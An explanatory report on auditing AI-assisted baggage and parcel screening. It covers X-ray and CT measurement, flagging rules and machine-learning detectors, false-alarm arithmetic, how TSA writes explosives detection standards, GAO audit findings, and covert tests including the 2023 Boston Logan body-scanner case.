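# Auditing AI-Assisted Baggage and Parcel Screening: What the Flagging Rules and the Training Data Leave Out

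## How automated screening decides which bags and parcels to flag

Automated screening uses scanners and software to pick out the few bags or parcels that someone should look at more closely. Airports use it on checked and cabin bags, and couriers, postal operators and customs services use it on parcels. They use it mainly because of the volume they handle. In September 2019, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at US airports, reported handling about 1.4 million checked bags and 5.1 million carry-on bags a day. The figures come from *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

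The security objective of screening is to prevent harm, such as the loss of an aircraft, but no machine measures that harm directly. A scanner measures how X-rays pass through matter, and software compares the measurements with a flagging rule, a written or coded statement of which items, materials or shipments must raise an alarm. An auditor checking whether the rule serves the objective has to start with what the scanner can measure.

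### What X-ray and CT scanners measure

X-rays weaken as they pass through matter. Physicists call this attenuation, and for a beam of a single energy crossing a uniform material it follows

I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, x the thickness of the material and μ its linear attenuation coefficient. Dense materials have a high μ, and so do materials made of heavy elements. When the beam crosses several objects the exponents add up. Each point in an ordinary X-ray picture therefore records a total along one line through the bag, and a thick piece of something light can leave the same total as a thin piece of something dense.

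Most of the attenuation in baggage scanners comes from two physical effects, photoelectric absorption and Compton scattering (Martz and Crawford, 2009, *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*). These respond differently to density and to atomic number (the number of protons in an element's nucleus), so a scanner can separate them by measuring at two energies along the same line and solving the two resulting equations. Two-dimensional scanners show the operator the result in false colour, using a look-up table that assigns a colour to each type of material (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*).

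Computed tomography (CT) deals with the overlap by rotating the source and detectors around the bag. A reconstruction program uses the many line totals to estimate μ in each voxel, a small cube of the three-dimensional picture. With readings at two energies, it can also estimate each voxel's density and effective atomic number, a single average figure for a compound or mixture. These estimates are never exact. Martz and Crawford list ten correction steps for problems such as scattered X-rays and electronic noise, but any uncorrected effects cause errors in the measured properties. A rule has to allow for those errors by covering a wider range of values, which includes more harmless goods. According to Cani and colleagues, most scanners in service still produce flat images because CT is slower and more expensive.

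### Matching a material to a listed range

A CT-based explosives detection system (EDS) estimates the properties of a bag's contents and raises an alarm when they meet criteria that TSA has set for listed explosives. Despite its name, it cannot detect explosives themselves, according to a 2013 study of false alarms by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A 2001 law required US airports to screen all checked baggage with explosives detection systems by the end of 2002, and most airports use CT-based ones.

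The software first divides the image into objects, then computes each object's density, mass and, where the scanner supplies it, atomic number. If the values fall in the range of a known explosive and there is enough of the material, the software flags the bag. CT provides no information about chemical composition, as Martz and Crawford point out, so the software also flags harmless items with the same density and atomic number. The National Academies' *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* lists cosmetics and foodstuffs among the possible causes of false alarms.

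A worked version exists that uses no dangerous material at all. Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *ALERT AATR Final Report*, describe a system that they developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, on images in which saline, rubber and clay played the part of the threats. The flagging rule is a file. For each material it gives a range of attenuation, with limits on mass and thickness. The software calculates how well every voxel fits each material, averages over neighbouring voxels so that a single noisy one counts for little, and joins adjacent voxels with the same best match into an object S. The object then gets a relevance score between 0 and 1:

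c(S) = P_material(S) × P_feature(S)

P_feature is itself a product with one term per physical feature, so an object with quite the wrong mass scores near zero however well its material fits. Objects that score above a cut-off raise the alarm. Saline overlaps a good deal with rubber in attenuation and much less with clay, so the software is likely to confuse saline with rubber more often than with clay. In the reported tests, the team picked one cut-off value by hand for all images and materials, which they considered less than optimal.

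This system needs no training images. Its rule is supplied as input, so anyone with clearance, including an auditor, can read it. Machine learning can do the same job. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, also from Livermore, compares a method that learns from statistical descriptions of the target materials with a deep learning method, which uses a many-layered network to find its own patterns in example images. The deep network was more powerful but needed large amounts of training data, so it adapted more slowly to new threats. Both methods ignored the shape of the threat, since US guidelines prohibit shape as a criterion for explosives because an explosive can come in any shape or size.

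### Recognising an object by its shape

Guns and knives are a different problem because they are identified mainly by shape. Software that detects them is called an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS). *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), by the Swiss security research centre CASRA, draws on a survey of manufacturers and describes the products of ten companies, nearly all of them built on deep learning. Essentially every product could detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, but only some could detect grenades, ammunition or power banks.

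To train such a detector, developers need scans in which people have drawn a box around each listed item and recorded its class, such as "gun" or "knife". The network, in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in a scan and outputs its own boxes, each with a score for every class. A training program measures how far this output is from the human labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process over the whole collection many times. Most providers told CASRA that training for one category takes hundreds if not thousands of images, and more if the items vary widely or resemble harmless things.

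The network's possible outputs are the classes on its label list and, usually, "nothing of interest". It treats any other kind of object as background or labels it as the class it most resembles. A low score therefore means only that the object does not look much like the labelled examples, and the object may still be dangerous. Engineers know this. A presentation on a project by the scanner maker Smiths Detection and Duke University, hosted by ALERT, a US research centre for explosives detection, describes characterising every prohibited item as impossible. A few of CASRA's providers said they already offered anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual rather than for listed objects, but most products rely on the list.

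Real scans of threat items are slow and expensive to make, so some developers paste images of threats into scans of harmless bags. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, has released 250 synthetic images for developers to train and test on, as Bordoloi (2026) reported. CASRA warned that a network trained on pasted images may learn to spot traces of the pasting instead of the weapon.

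Detectors of this kind do not keep learning at the airport. All the providers in the survey expected to keep the software fixed in operation, and most said they use feedback from the field to improve it through updates, after any necessary recertification. One reason CASRA gives is that hardly any real bag contains a threat, so software that adjusted itself on the job might end up never alarming, since that would be correct for nearly every bag.

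### Thresholds, missed threats and false alarms

Whether the software matches materials or recognises shapes, it raises an alarm only when a score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it flags more threats but also more harmless bags. Better scanners and software can improve this trade-off, but somebody still has to choose the threshold for each system, and that choice is as much about policy as engineering.

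The probability of detection is the share of threat items of a stated kind that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags or parcels that do. A detection standard, the official document that names the threats a machine must find, sets a minimum probability of detection and a maximum false alarm rate. The National Academies found that people in the field used "false alarm rate" loosely, sometimes counting only the software's mistakes and sometimes also counting bags on which the scanner could reach no decision.

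A system can have a high probability of detection and a low false alarm rate even when almost every alarm is false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 bags, 10 of which contain a threat, a system with a 90% probability of detection and a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 9 bags that contain a threat and about 50,000 that don't.

| Invented example | Bags | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
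| Contain a threat | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 50,000 | 949,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,009 | 949,991 |

Nine alarms in 50,009 are real, or about one in 5,557. The software is still useful, because a bag picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of holding a threat, and a flagged bag is about 18 times as likely to hold one (roughly 90% divided by 5%). If a lower threshold caught the tenth threat but doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, staff would have to clear another 50,000 harmless bags to find one more dangerous one.

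In US checked baggage screening, an officer first looks at the image of a bag that set off an alarm and may release it. Otherwise, the bag goes to a room where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive, and anything still unexplained goes to a disposal team. The National Academies reported a TSA estimate that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year. They also cited studies suggesting that screeners who see repeated false alarms come to expect the next alarm to be false.

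Checked bags that raise no alarm go onto the aircraft without anyone looking at their images. This is close to alarm-only screening, in which a person sees an image only if the software flagged it or it was picked at random. A missed threat leaves no record, and real threats are so rare that auditors can learn almost nothing about the probability of detection from daily operation. That figure has to come from tests with planted items. Auditors can measure the false alarm rate on the stream of commerce, the ordinary bags and parcels that pass through. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide because, in the example above, software that never alarmed would be right 99.999% of the time.

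Manufacturers' own figures deserve similar caution. The manufacturers that responded to CASRA reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all item categories, with average false alarm rates below 5%. Each had used its own set of items, so CASRA treated the figures as rough estimates and did not compare them. Three years later, the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) still described such claims as difficult to verify independently.

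### What an auditor compares

An audit needs to compare the security objective, the flagging rule, the data developers used to build and test the software, and the software's performance in use. The rule may not fully meet the objective, the data may not cover everything the rule is meant to flag, and the software may perform worse in use than it did in testing.

A specification gap consists of threats that matter to the screening objective but that the flagging rule does not cover. The National Academies wrote that TSA had the CT systems then at US airports tuned only to certain explosives, and that work on additional materials could follow once false alarms came down. Such a machine might pass an unlisted material and still meet its specification. Certification will not expose this gap, because the laboratory tests against the same list.

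A coverage gap occurs when a rule covers an item that the training or test images represent poorly or not at all. For example, Cani and colleagues describe HiXray, a public collection of 45,364 X-ray images that labels eight classes of everyday object and has no firearms or knives. A detector trained only on HiXray could not identify a pistol, even if the rule required it. Gaps in commercial systems are likely to be narrower. European rules forbid passengers to carry firearm parts as well as whole firearms, and the EU Global Threats programme notes that authorities are seizing relatively more parts than before, while images of parts remain scarce and costly to produce.

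The field gap is the difference between performance in certification tests and performance on real bags and parcels. In 2015 and 2016 DHS took some explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners out of airports and retested them in its laboratory. GAO reported that some units of each type no longer met the required probability of detection, the false alarm limit, or both, and that officials attributed this to poor maintenance. Those machines are small enough to carry to a laboratory. The published evidence on large CT scanners is thinner and mostly concerns false alarms. TSA recognised that false alarm rates could be substantially higher at airports than in certification. The test bags are one likely reason. Martz and Crawford explain that the laboratory reused a preserved set with no fragile, perishable or valuable contents, so it did not represent what passengers pack. They add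 that a committee looking into the matter had heard no evidence that detection in the field matched detection in the laboratory.

Regular calibration checks that an explosives detection system correctly displays a test object of known density, but GAO found that a machine could pass this check after it had become worse at detecting explosives. Officials told GAO that testing with live explosives inside an airport was not feasible. One alternative is a simulant, a harmless material made to look like an explosive to a particular type of scanner.

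It is useful to distinguish the gaps because they have different remedies, and fixing one can create another. Adding a threat to the rule closes a specification gap, but if the software learns from examples, it also opens a coverage gap until somebody collects the images. Paglieroni and colleagues gave this as a reason to build a system that needs no training, since existing images may not represent a newly written rule. They also noted that, under the process at the time, any change to the specification required certifying the hardware and software again.

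### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

All the rules so far list what is forbidden, and whatever the list omits goes through. Broad wording can reduce these omissions when a person applies the rule. The European list for cabin baggage, in the *Extract from Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* published by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, bans devices "capable, or appearing capable" of causing serious injury by discharging a projectile. A screener can apply that phrase to an object nobody has seen before. A detector with a fixed set of classes cannot, so somebody has to translate the phrase into a closed list, which can create a specification gap even when the law is broad.

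The alternative is to list what is permitted and flag everything else, which would catch a new threat even if nobody had foreseen it. This can work where the contents are few and known in advance, as with a factory that ships the same sealed product every day, but luggage is more varied and less predictable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmless bag holds 50 objects and the software correctly recognises each as permitted 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 50 pass is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so nearly four in ten harmless bags would raise an alarm. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 99.9% accuracy on every object, including newly released products. Among the main public datasets that Cani and colleagues tabulate, the longest class list has 370 entries, and most have 20 or fewer.

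Anomaly detection is a compromise between the two, since it learns what ordinary bags look like instead of listing their contents. It has a milder form of the same difficulty, because ordinary bags vary widely and most of what is unusual is harmless.

### Scans and shipment records

Customs and cargo staff also use "flagging" for risk scoring, which doesn't involve an image. A risk-scoring system uses the shipment's record, which lists the sender and recipient, the declared contents, value, weight, origin and route. It may apply rules written by officers or a model trained on the results of past inspections, and it ranks shipments for inspection or scanning. A high score means that the record resembles those of earlier shipments that had problems, or that it meets a condition in the rules, but it is not evidence of what is physically in the box.

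The four comparisons still apply, but shipment records are labeled differently from images. Developers of image software can scan a weapon and label the image with certainty. The label on a shipment record usually depends on whether an officer opened the parcel and what the officer found.

### Who sets the rules, who certifies and who audits

In the United States, TSA writes the classified detection standards with technical support from the DHS Science and Technology Directorate. The directorate's Transportation Security Laboratory tests a manufacturer's equipment, and TSA certifies it based on the results. The equipment then goes through trials at selected airports before TSA buys it. GAO audits these arrangements for Congress. The DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, has run covert tests in which undercover testers try to carry test items through screening in operation.

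Europe divides the work among more bodies. EU law sets common standards and the Commission adds detailed measures, while each member state designates an authority to audit airports and airlines and enforce the rules. The Commission also carries out inspections, some unannounced, according to EUR-Lex's *Civil aviation security*, the EU's summary of the law. Amendments by the European Commission (2023) extended the detailed measures to APIDS software. Equipment is tested through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, and the list of tested products from ECAC (2026) includes APIDS software at Standard 1. The authority in each member state decides whether to approve listed equipment, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. For several kinds of equipment, including EDS, the Commission also grants an "EU Stamp" to models tested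 under this process.

Under *Article 102* of the EU's AI Act, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed measures on technical specifications and approval for security equipment that involves AI.

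## US explosives standards: how a threat is turned into a detection rule

Specification gaps begin when people write the rule. The fullest public account of how US explosives detection rules are written is GAO's *Aviation Security* (December 2019), the same audit that reported on poorly maintained trace detectors and liquid scanners. The auditors read approved standards, internal memos and reports on individual materials, and interviewed officials at TSA and at the DHS Science and Technology Directorate (S&T), which coordinates the laboratory work. In the process they describe, which involves no machine learning, officials and scientists decide what counts as a threat and write it into a standard, and manufacturers then have to produce equipment that meets it.

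### Deciding what to study

Officials told GAO that TSA may start work on a standard for reasons such as intelligence about a new homemade explosive, new information about the makeup of a known material, or a scanner that can find smaller amounts of explosive.

TSA also keeps a ranked list, drawn up in 2016, of about 300 military and homemade explosives that it considered the most likely to be used in an attack on US aviation. The ranking is based on factors such as availability, stability and performance, so it is partly a forecast about attackers, and it can go out of date as materials become easier to get or more people learn to make the explosives. Before a scanner will raise an alarm for a listed explosive, a standard has to cover that explosive and the scanner has to meet the standard. GAO did not publish how many of the 300 the standards cover, and an auditor with clearance should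 probably ask for that number first.

Once TSA has picked a material, S&T uses a computer model to estimate some of its properties, including its effective atomic number. For some materials, S&T also detonates a sample and compares the blast with that of known explosives. Officials use this comparison to calculate the threat mass, the smallest amount they consider a threat to civil aviation. By 2019, S&T was relying less on modelling software because it could now detonate real explosives and measure the blast directly.

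The threat mass expresses potential harm as a weight. If it is too high, machines can miss dangerous amounts of a listed explosive, and no test against the standard will reveal the problem. The comparison also measures only blast, so a material that does its damage mainly by fire would need a different test. S&T acknowledged in a note printed in the audit that blast damage is much harder to predict for homemade explosives, because they detonate differently from conventional ones in ways that are not well understood.

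An earlier audit, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011), describes an attempt to base the threat mass on better evidence. Until then, officials had relied largely on test explosions in retired aircraft hulls on the ground, which were too expensive to run often. In 2007 S&T and TSA began Project Newton, in which three national laboratories used computers to simulate explosions on aircraft. The two agencies had spent about $12.5 million on the modelling by the end of fiscal year 2009. In March 2010 a review panel recommended validating the models before using them to change the requirements, and that December TSA still could not say when it would use the results.

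### Choosing mixtures and making samples

A homemade explosive has no fixed recipe, so S&T has to model and test several formulations in different proportions. TSA uses the results to decide which ones will represent the material. GAO adds in a footnote that S&T concentrates on mixtures that can detonate and that the adversary is expected to have the technical ability to make.

Restricting the standard to likely mixtures is reasonable, since nobody can test every mixture. But the rule then depends on an intelligence estimate of attackers' skills, even though it looks purely physical. If attackers are more capable than expected, or become so later, the rule stays the same until somebody reviews it. The finished standard consists of masses, densities and percentages, so a reader could not tell what its writers had assumed about those skills. An auditor would need the estimate itself, with its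 date and the reasons for it.

S&T then works out how someone could make the material and prepares samples. The production method can change the material's makeup, and an explosive's density varies with its preparation. If the samples cover only part of that variation, every later step based on them will also cover only part of it.

### The region of responsibility

S&T scans the samples in an explosives detection system and in a micro-CT scanner, which is designed for small specimens. The Transportation Security Laboratory verifies the data, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses them to define what officials call a region of responsibility, a region on a plot of density against effective atomic number. Developers use it to write software that recognises explosives whose properties fall within that region.

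Livermore's version of the window is preliminary. TSA and S&T discuss it, and TSA decides on the final boundary. That makes sense, because the boundary determines how many harmless items the machines will flag, and TSA has to deal with the consequences. It also means that a window can change between the laboratory and the standard for reasons unrelated to the explosive. An auditor would want to see both versions and an explanation of any difference.

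TSA and S&T also use the region to check whether the machines already at airports can detect the material. If they can, TSA does not pay for new software. In either case, TSA drafts a standard, which generally sets a minimum mass, a density range, a required probability of detection and a false alarm limit. Senior managers review the draft before approving it.

Even with a complete list, a required detection rate below 100% allows some misses. According to GAO, certification applies the required rate to each category of explosive. If the laboratory pools its results within a category, a machine could detect one material poorly and still pass because it detects the others well.

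### A window in invented units

Suppose a scanner measures density and effective atomic number on scales from 0 to 100, in arbitrary units that don't correspond to any real material. A listed explosive, L, has a density of 45 and an atomic number of 25. The scanner's readings can be off by anything less than 5 units on either scale, so the rule's author draws the boundary as a rectangle from 40 to 50 in density and 20 to 30 in atomic number, which contains every reading of L.

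An unlisted explosive, U, has the same atomic number and a density of 55. Its readings fall between 50 and 60, outside the rectangle, so the machine lets U through every time and still passes certification. A variant of L that nobody sampled could also fall outside the rectangle, even though L is on the list.

Now suppose that harmless objects lie evenly across the whole map. The rectangle covers 100 of the 10,000 square units, so 1% of harmless objects fall inside. If each bag holds five objects heavy enough to count, and their positions are independent, the chance that a harmless bag raises an alarm is

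1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 4.9%

To catch U with the same margin for error, the author has to extend the rectangle to a density of 60. This doubles its area and raises the false alarm rate to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Adding this one material causes about 47,000 more alarms per million harmless bags.

People pack a great deal of some materials and very little of others, so the number of false alarms added by widening a detection window depends on how often people pack the materials in the added range.

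| Share of harmless objects in the added strip (invented) | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (few everyday goods) | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 1% (even spread) | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% (many everyday goods) | 4.9% | 18.5% |

Two equally dangerous explosives can therefore have very different chances of getting into a standard. Homemade ones are often less likely to be included, because many consist of common commercial products and are hard to tell apart from harmless gels and liquids.

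Measuring more accurately helps more than moving the boundary. If the scanner's error fell from 5 units to 2, and the margin existed only to allow for that error, L and U would each need a box 4 units wide and 4 high. If harmless objects were spread evenly, the two boxes together would contain 0.32% of them, giving a false alarm rate of about 1.6%. That is a third of the old scanner's rate for L alone. Real gains would be smaller, because mixtures that vary a lot need wide boxes however accurate the scanner is.

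### What the auditors found in the files

GAO reviewed all seven material assessments that TSA and S&T had used to support new standards in fiscal years 2014 to 2018, and found that S&T had followed the same steps for each material. GAO did not judge whether the testing was sufficient, and its consistency check left out the blast comparisons. The finding therefore does not show that S&T drew the windows in the right place.

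The records were worse than the procedure. In five of the seven assessments, TSA and S&T had not consistently documented key steps, such as how laboratories prepared the samples. Three assessments cited no standard procedure for at least one of the laboratories involved, and two recorded that one or more laboratories had not supplied the information. One did not describe how its samples were made, although it stated that the production method could affect the makeup of the material and therefore whether scanners would detect it. If scanners later missed that explosive, anyone investigating would have had trouble telling whether the samples were the cause.

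TSA had lost the reasoning behind some of its older standards. A senior TSA official told the auditors that he had ordered new blast comparisons because the values in an earlier standard looked more conservative than he expected, and no document explained where they came from. The people who had approved them had left the agency. TSA also had no record of why it had rejected a proposed standard for trace detectors. This second gap is arguably more serious for an auditor, because rejecting a proposal can leave a threat off the list.

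The written guidance was out of date as well. TSA issued it in December 2015, and as of August 2019 it still referred to offices that no longer existed and working groups that TSA did not convene. It also called for an annual assessment of emerging threats, which TSA no longer carried out. A senior official explained that threats were emerging more often and that the agency now processed intelligence continuously.

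This is a fair reason to stop waiting for an annual meeting. But while continuous processing responds to new reports, a scheduled review makes somebody re-examine materials that no recent report has mentioned and old assumptions about what attackers can make. Federal law provides for a periodic review. GAO wrote in 2011 that it covers which explosives pose the most significant threat to aircraft, how much of each could cause catastrophic damage, and what existing or near-term equipment can reliably detect.

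DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations to update the guidance and document key decisions, and said that a new manual, completed in September 2019, addressed both. The recommendations page for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) now lists both as implemented. GAO accepted the manual as meeting the recommendation on guidance. It closed the recommendation on documentation after TSA supplied a new material assessment in July 2022 that documented the sample preparation, production methods and laboratory procedures. One good assessment is evidence that TSA can follow its new rule, but little evidence that it always does. GAO did not report that TSA had restored the annual review or reconstructed the missing reasoning behind its older standards.

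### From standard to airport

A new standard has no effect at airports until TSA deploys equipment that meets it. For the standards GAO reviewed, developing, certifying, testing and deploying that equipment took two to seven years. For one trace detection standard, the process took four years for one manufacturer's machines and seven for another's, even though only the software had to change. In August 2019, officials said all of TSA's fully deployed screening equipment met standards approved in 2012 or earlier, and for each type of equipment TSA had approved two or three newer standards that it had not yet put into effect.

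The history of the standards for checked-baggage scanners shows how this happens.

| Standard for checked-baggage EDS | Approved | Position in August 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.8 | January 2010 | All 1,658 machines met it |
| 7.1 | January 2012 | Not put into effect, because TSA moved resources to 7.2 |
| 7.2 | April 2014 | Testing and deployment under way |
| 7.3 | January 2018 | Not put into effect in full, because TSA moved resources to a subset of it |

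Officials expected the whole fleet to be on the 2014 standard by September 2023, more than nine years after its approval and more than five years after TSA approved a successor.

Part of the delay is deliberate. TSA told GAO that it writes standards without regard to what current machines can do, to give manufacturers a target and justify research. Manufacturers had not managed to build body scanners that met the two standards approved in 2016. In other cases, TSA expected a new type of machine to replace the old one, or decided that existing machines already did most of what a new standard required. These reasons are defensible, but the delay makes the newest standard a poor guide to what an airport's machines flag, so an auditor has to find out which version of the standard each machine runs.

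A rule's side effects can also stop it. In 2016 TSA installed software aimed at one specific threat on a limited number of body scanners, tested how it affected operations, and then halted the rollout. The documents TSA gave GAO did not explain how officials had weighed the added protection against the cost and disruption.

During a rollout, TSA generally equips the airports with the most passengers first and works down to the smallest, so smaller airports tend to keep the old rule longer. This order covers most passengers early, since the three largest of TSA's five airport categories handle 98% of domestic passengers. It fits less well with TSA officials' working assumption that a terrorist could enter the system through any airport, which implies that the system remains exposed to a threat until the last airport has the update. GAO could not tell how far TSA had considered this risk and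 recommended that TSA document its reasoning. That recommendation was still open in February 2026, when TSA told GAO that it would reassess its deployment guidance.

### Machines that ran to older rules

The 2011 audit examined the same delay in the scanners themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration, then in charge of aviation security, set detection requirements for checked-baggage scanners in 1998. TSA revised them in 2005 and again in January 2010, each time to address newer threats. In October 2010 it owned 2,297 of these scanners, 1,938 of them installed at airports. GAO reported that in January 2011 "some number" of the machines were detecting explosives at the 2005 level and the rest at the 1998 level, so none was operating at the 2010 level. DHS considered the exact split sensitive and had it removed from the public version.

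Officials gave GAO a different account of the same period for the 2019 audit. They said the machines already had the capabilities specified in the standard approved in January 2010 because they met a comparable Federal Aviation Administration standard. The public reports do not explain how this account fits with the 2011 findings.

Some machines had software for the 2005 requirements, but TSA had not switched it on. TSA first wanted to compare false alarm rates under the two sets of requirements and find out whether airports would need more staff to deal with the alarms. It put off these tests because it expected Project Newton to change the requirements again, and in December 2007 it formally suspended the full introduction of the 2005 requirements. When Project Newton produced no timely results, TSA issued the 2010 requirements instead. It expected to finish the tests in 2011. This is the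 same trade-off as in the invented window, but across a national fleet. TSA left the wider rule off partly because nobody had yet measured how many more false alarms it would cause or whether they would require more staff.

Manufacturers lacked the data they needed to meet the 2010 requirements. To write their software, they needed scans of the newly listed explosives, some of which were too unstable for them to handle. Government laboratories first supplied micro-CT scans of small, safer samples, but five of the six manufacturers told GAO that these were of limited use. They needed scans of the full threat mass, made on their own machines, and TSA had distributed only some of these by the time of the audit. The rule therefore listed explosives before all the data for detecting them was available. This left a coverage gap in software that may never have used machine learning.

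The 2010 requirements widened the range of explosives that scanners would have to detect, but the trace detectors that staff use to follow up alarms were not required to detect some of the new ones. A scanner could correctly flag one of these explosives, and staff could then clear the bag partly because the trace detector missed it. TSA officials pointed out that airports have other layers of security, but agreed that they had not yet settled on equipment or procedures to close this gap.

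GAO made six recommendations, including one for a plan to bring new and existing machines up to the latest requirements. DHS agreed with all six, but on this one it said only that it would evaluate the newest certified software and install it on existing machines if the effect on operations was minimal. GAO objected that this was less than it had recommended. The status page for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) now lists all six as implemented.

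### Whether the process is too slow

In a 2026 commentary in HSToday, a homeland security news site, a writer with more than 20 years in aviation security argues that the delay is itself a danger. Careful standard-setting, certification and procurement used to be a strength, the writer says, but are now "becoming a vulnerability" because AI helps attackers develop new methods faster than governments can respond. The commentary is an opinion piece and does not measure how fast attackers are moving, but its claim that a response often takes years agrees with GAO's figures. The restriction to mixtures within an adversary's expected abilities also looks weaker if AI can raise those abilities quickly.

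Not every step can go faster. TSA tried to save time on the 2010 requirements by buying scanners while the laboratories were still collecting data on the explosives. The purchase slipped by at least seven months, and TSA went back to finishing the data first. Laboratories can't safely rush making and scanning unstable materials, and a detection window drawn from too few samples would be wrong.

Most of the years lost after 2005 went to waiting for a better standard and putting off a staffing test, neither of which laboratory work required. Where machines can take a new rule as software, the last step can cover a whole fleet without new hardware. Canada's airport screening authority (CATSA) recently upgraded the detection algorithm on all its checked-baggage scanners of one CT model, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint*, partly to align them with its partners' machines.

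## Undercover tests at US airport checkpoints

Covert tests can find weaknesses that certification does not test for, because their results depend on the officers and procedures at a working checkpoint as well as on the scanner.

The best documented US cases involve body scanners, which look for objects hidden on a passenger, rather than bag scanners. They are still useful here because TSA writes the detection standards for both kinds of scanner. In its published account of the Boston case below, TSA refers to the scanner's software only as an algorithm, so it's unclear whether it used machine learning. Much of what the other tests measured was human screeners' work.

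### Two missed alarms at Boston Logan

On the evening of March 11, 2023, an explosives specialist at Boston Logan International Airport was training an officer with an imitation explosive. The officer carried it through three body scanners, and none raised an alarm. The manager on duty stopped using the scanners and sent passengers through metal detectors instead. Later that evening, his superiors told him to recalibrate the machines and put them back into service if they passed. All three passed. He then learned that a scanner at the same checkpoint had also failed to raise an alarm in a test on March 2 or 3 (his messages give both dates).

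The manager recommended keeping the scanners out of use until someone solved the problem. He complained to the DHS Inspector General and to TSA's hotline. In July the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees, found a substantial likelihood that he had revealed a specific danger to public safety. The law then required an investigation. The Inspector General declined to carry it out, so TSA investigated itself.

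TSA (2024) concluded that the scanners had not missed any known threat. The imitation explosive was a training aid that let officers see and feel what an explosive is like. TSA's explosives laboratory confirmed that it fell outside the parameters the scanner was designed to detect. The laboratory also found it severely degraded, but did not receive it until January 2024, so its condition on the night is uncertain. The program manager for the scanners said TSA had intended the training kit's simulants for X-ray machines. A supervisor of explosives specialists in Boston told investigators that he didn't know whether the aid would show up on the scanner.

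Those findings explained the result for the training aid but not for the earlier test. TSA addressed both in a further reply in 2025 and accepted that the earlier test was valid. In certification, detection for that scenario had been near 100% under standard conditions, and updated software later detected the item. The training aid was not a valid simulant for that scanner, so the scanner was not required to detect it. TSA also stated that its detection standards list threats, not permitted items.

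Staff had originally recorded the valid test as invalid. Under TSA's handbook for local covert tests, a test is invalid when the item does not make the machine alarm as intended. Staff then recalibrate the machine and can return it to service if that works. This rule makes some sense for testing officers, who can't respond to an alarm that doesn't sound, but an auditor of the machine needs to see missed alarms. If TSA leaves invalid tests out of its detection rates, as the name suggests, scanners could miss the same item at many airports without lowering those rates. Recalibration also doesn't prove that a machine detects explosives well, since GAO found that bag scanners could pass a calibration check after they had become worse at it.

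The earlier Boston test looks like a field gap, although one miss is weak evidence. A scanner that detects an item 98% of the time, to use an invented figure, will miss about one attempt in 50 even when it is working properly. In 1,000 tests, chance alone would produce about 20 misses, and someone would have to check whether misses cluster on particular machines or software versions to tell chance from a fault. The updated software detected the item, which suggests that the old software was to blame, but a fair comparison would run both versions through the same test many times. An auditor should also ask what "standard conditions" means, because a laboratory detection rate applies at an airport only to the extent that the passengers and machines there resemble those in the laboratory.

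### When "not on the list" is a good answer

A simulant can feel like the real explosive and still have the wrong physical properties for a particular scanner. A scanner that does not flag such a simulant might still detect the real explosive, so TSA's answer about the training aid is a good one if the question is whether the scanner works as specified.

Whether the specification covers what it should is a separate question, and the answer depends on two facts about the test.

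| Does the standard cover the real threat? | Does the test item match that threat for this scanner? | What a missed alarm means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The machine missed something it should detect |
| Yes | No | Nothing about the machine |
| No | Yes | There is a specification gap |
| No | No | Nothing about the machine, though the threat is still missing from the standard |

TSA established that the training aid did not match, but it did not establish whether the standard covers the real explosive the aid imitated. To settle that, TSA would have to say whether it does and give results from a simulant that suits the scanner. It may have done this privately, since it gave the special counsel's staff a classified briefing on the scanner and its algorithm in November 2023.

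If the item had been a faithful copy of a dangerous material, it would have been circular to say that missing it was not a failure because it was "not on the list", since the purpose of the audit is to check whether the list is complete.

Outsiders find it hard to check what TSA's detection standards leave out, partly because, according to TSA, the standards list threats, not permitted items. The list looks the same whether officials studied a material and judged it harmless, left it out because it would cause too many false alarms, or never thought of it. An auditor can tell these cases apart only if TSA records why it rejected something, and TSA had not done so for one proposed trace detection standard.

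### What the inspector general's testers found

In 2015 the DHS Inspector General's auditors found "extremely high failure rates" in the use of body scanners, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*. ABC News reported at the time that screening had failed in 67 of 70 tests, or about 95%. John Roth, then Inspector General, told a House subcommittee that the results had not surprised TSA, because the agency's own covert tests had shown similar failures (Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*).

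The auditors tested again in 2017. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80% and faults in screeners' work, equipment and procedures. The report is classified, and the figure comes from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC News, as International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* also noted. The Inspector General reportedly made eight recommendations, all classified. TSA said it took the findings very seriously, and it had already begun piloting CT scanners for carry-on bags.

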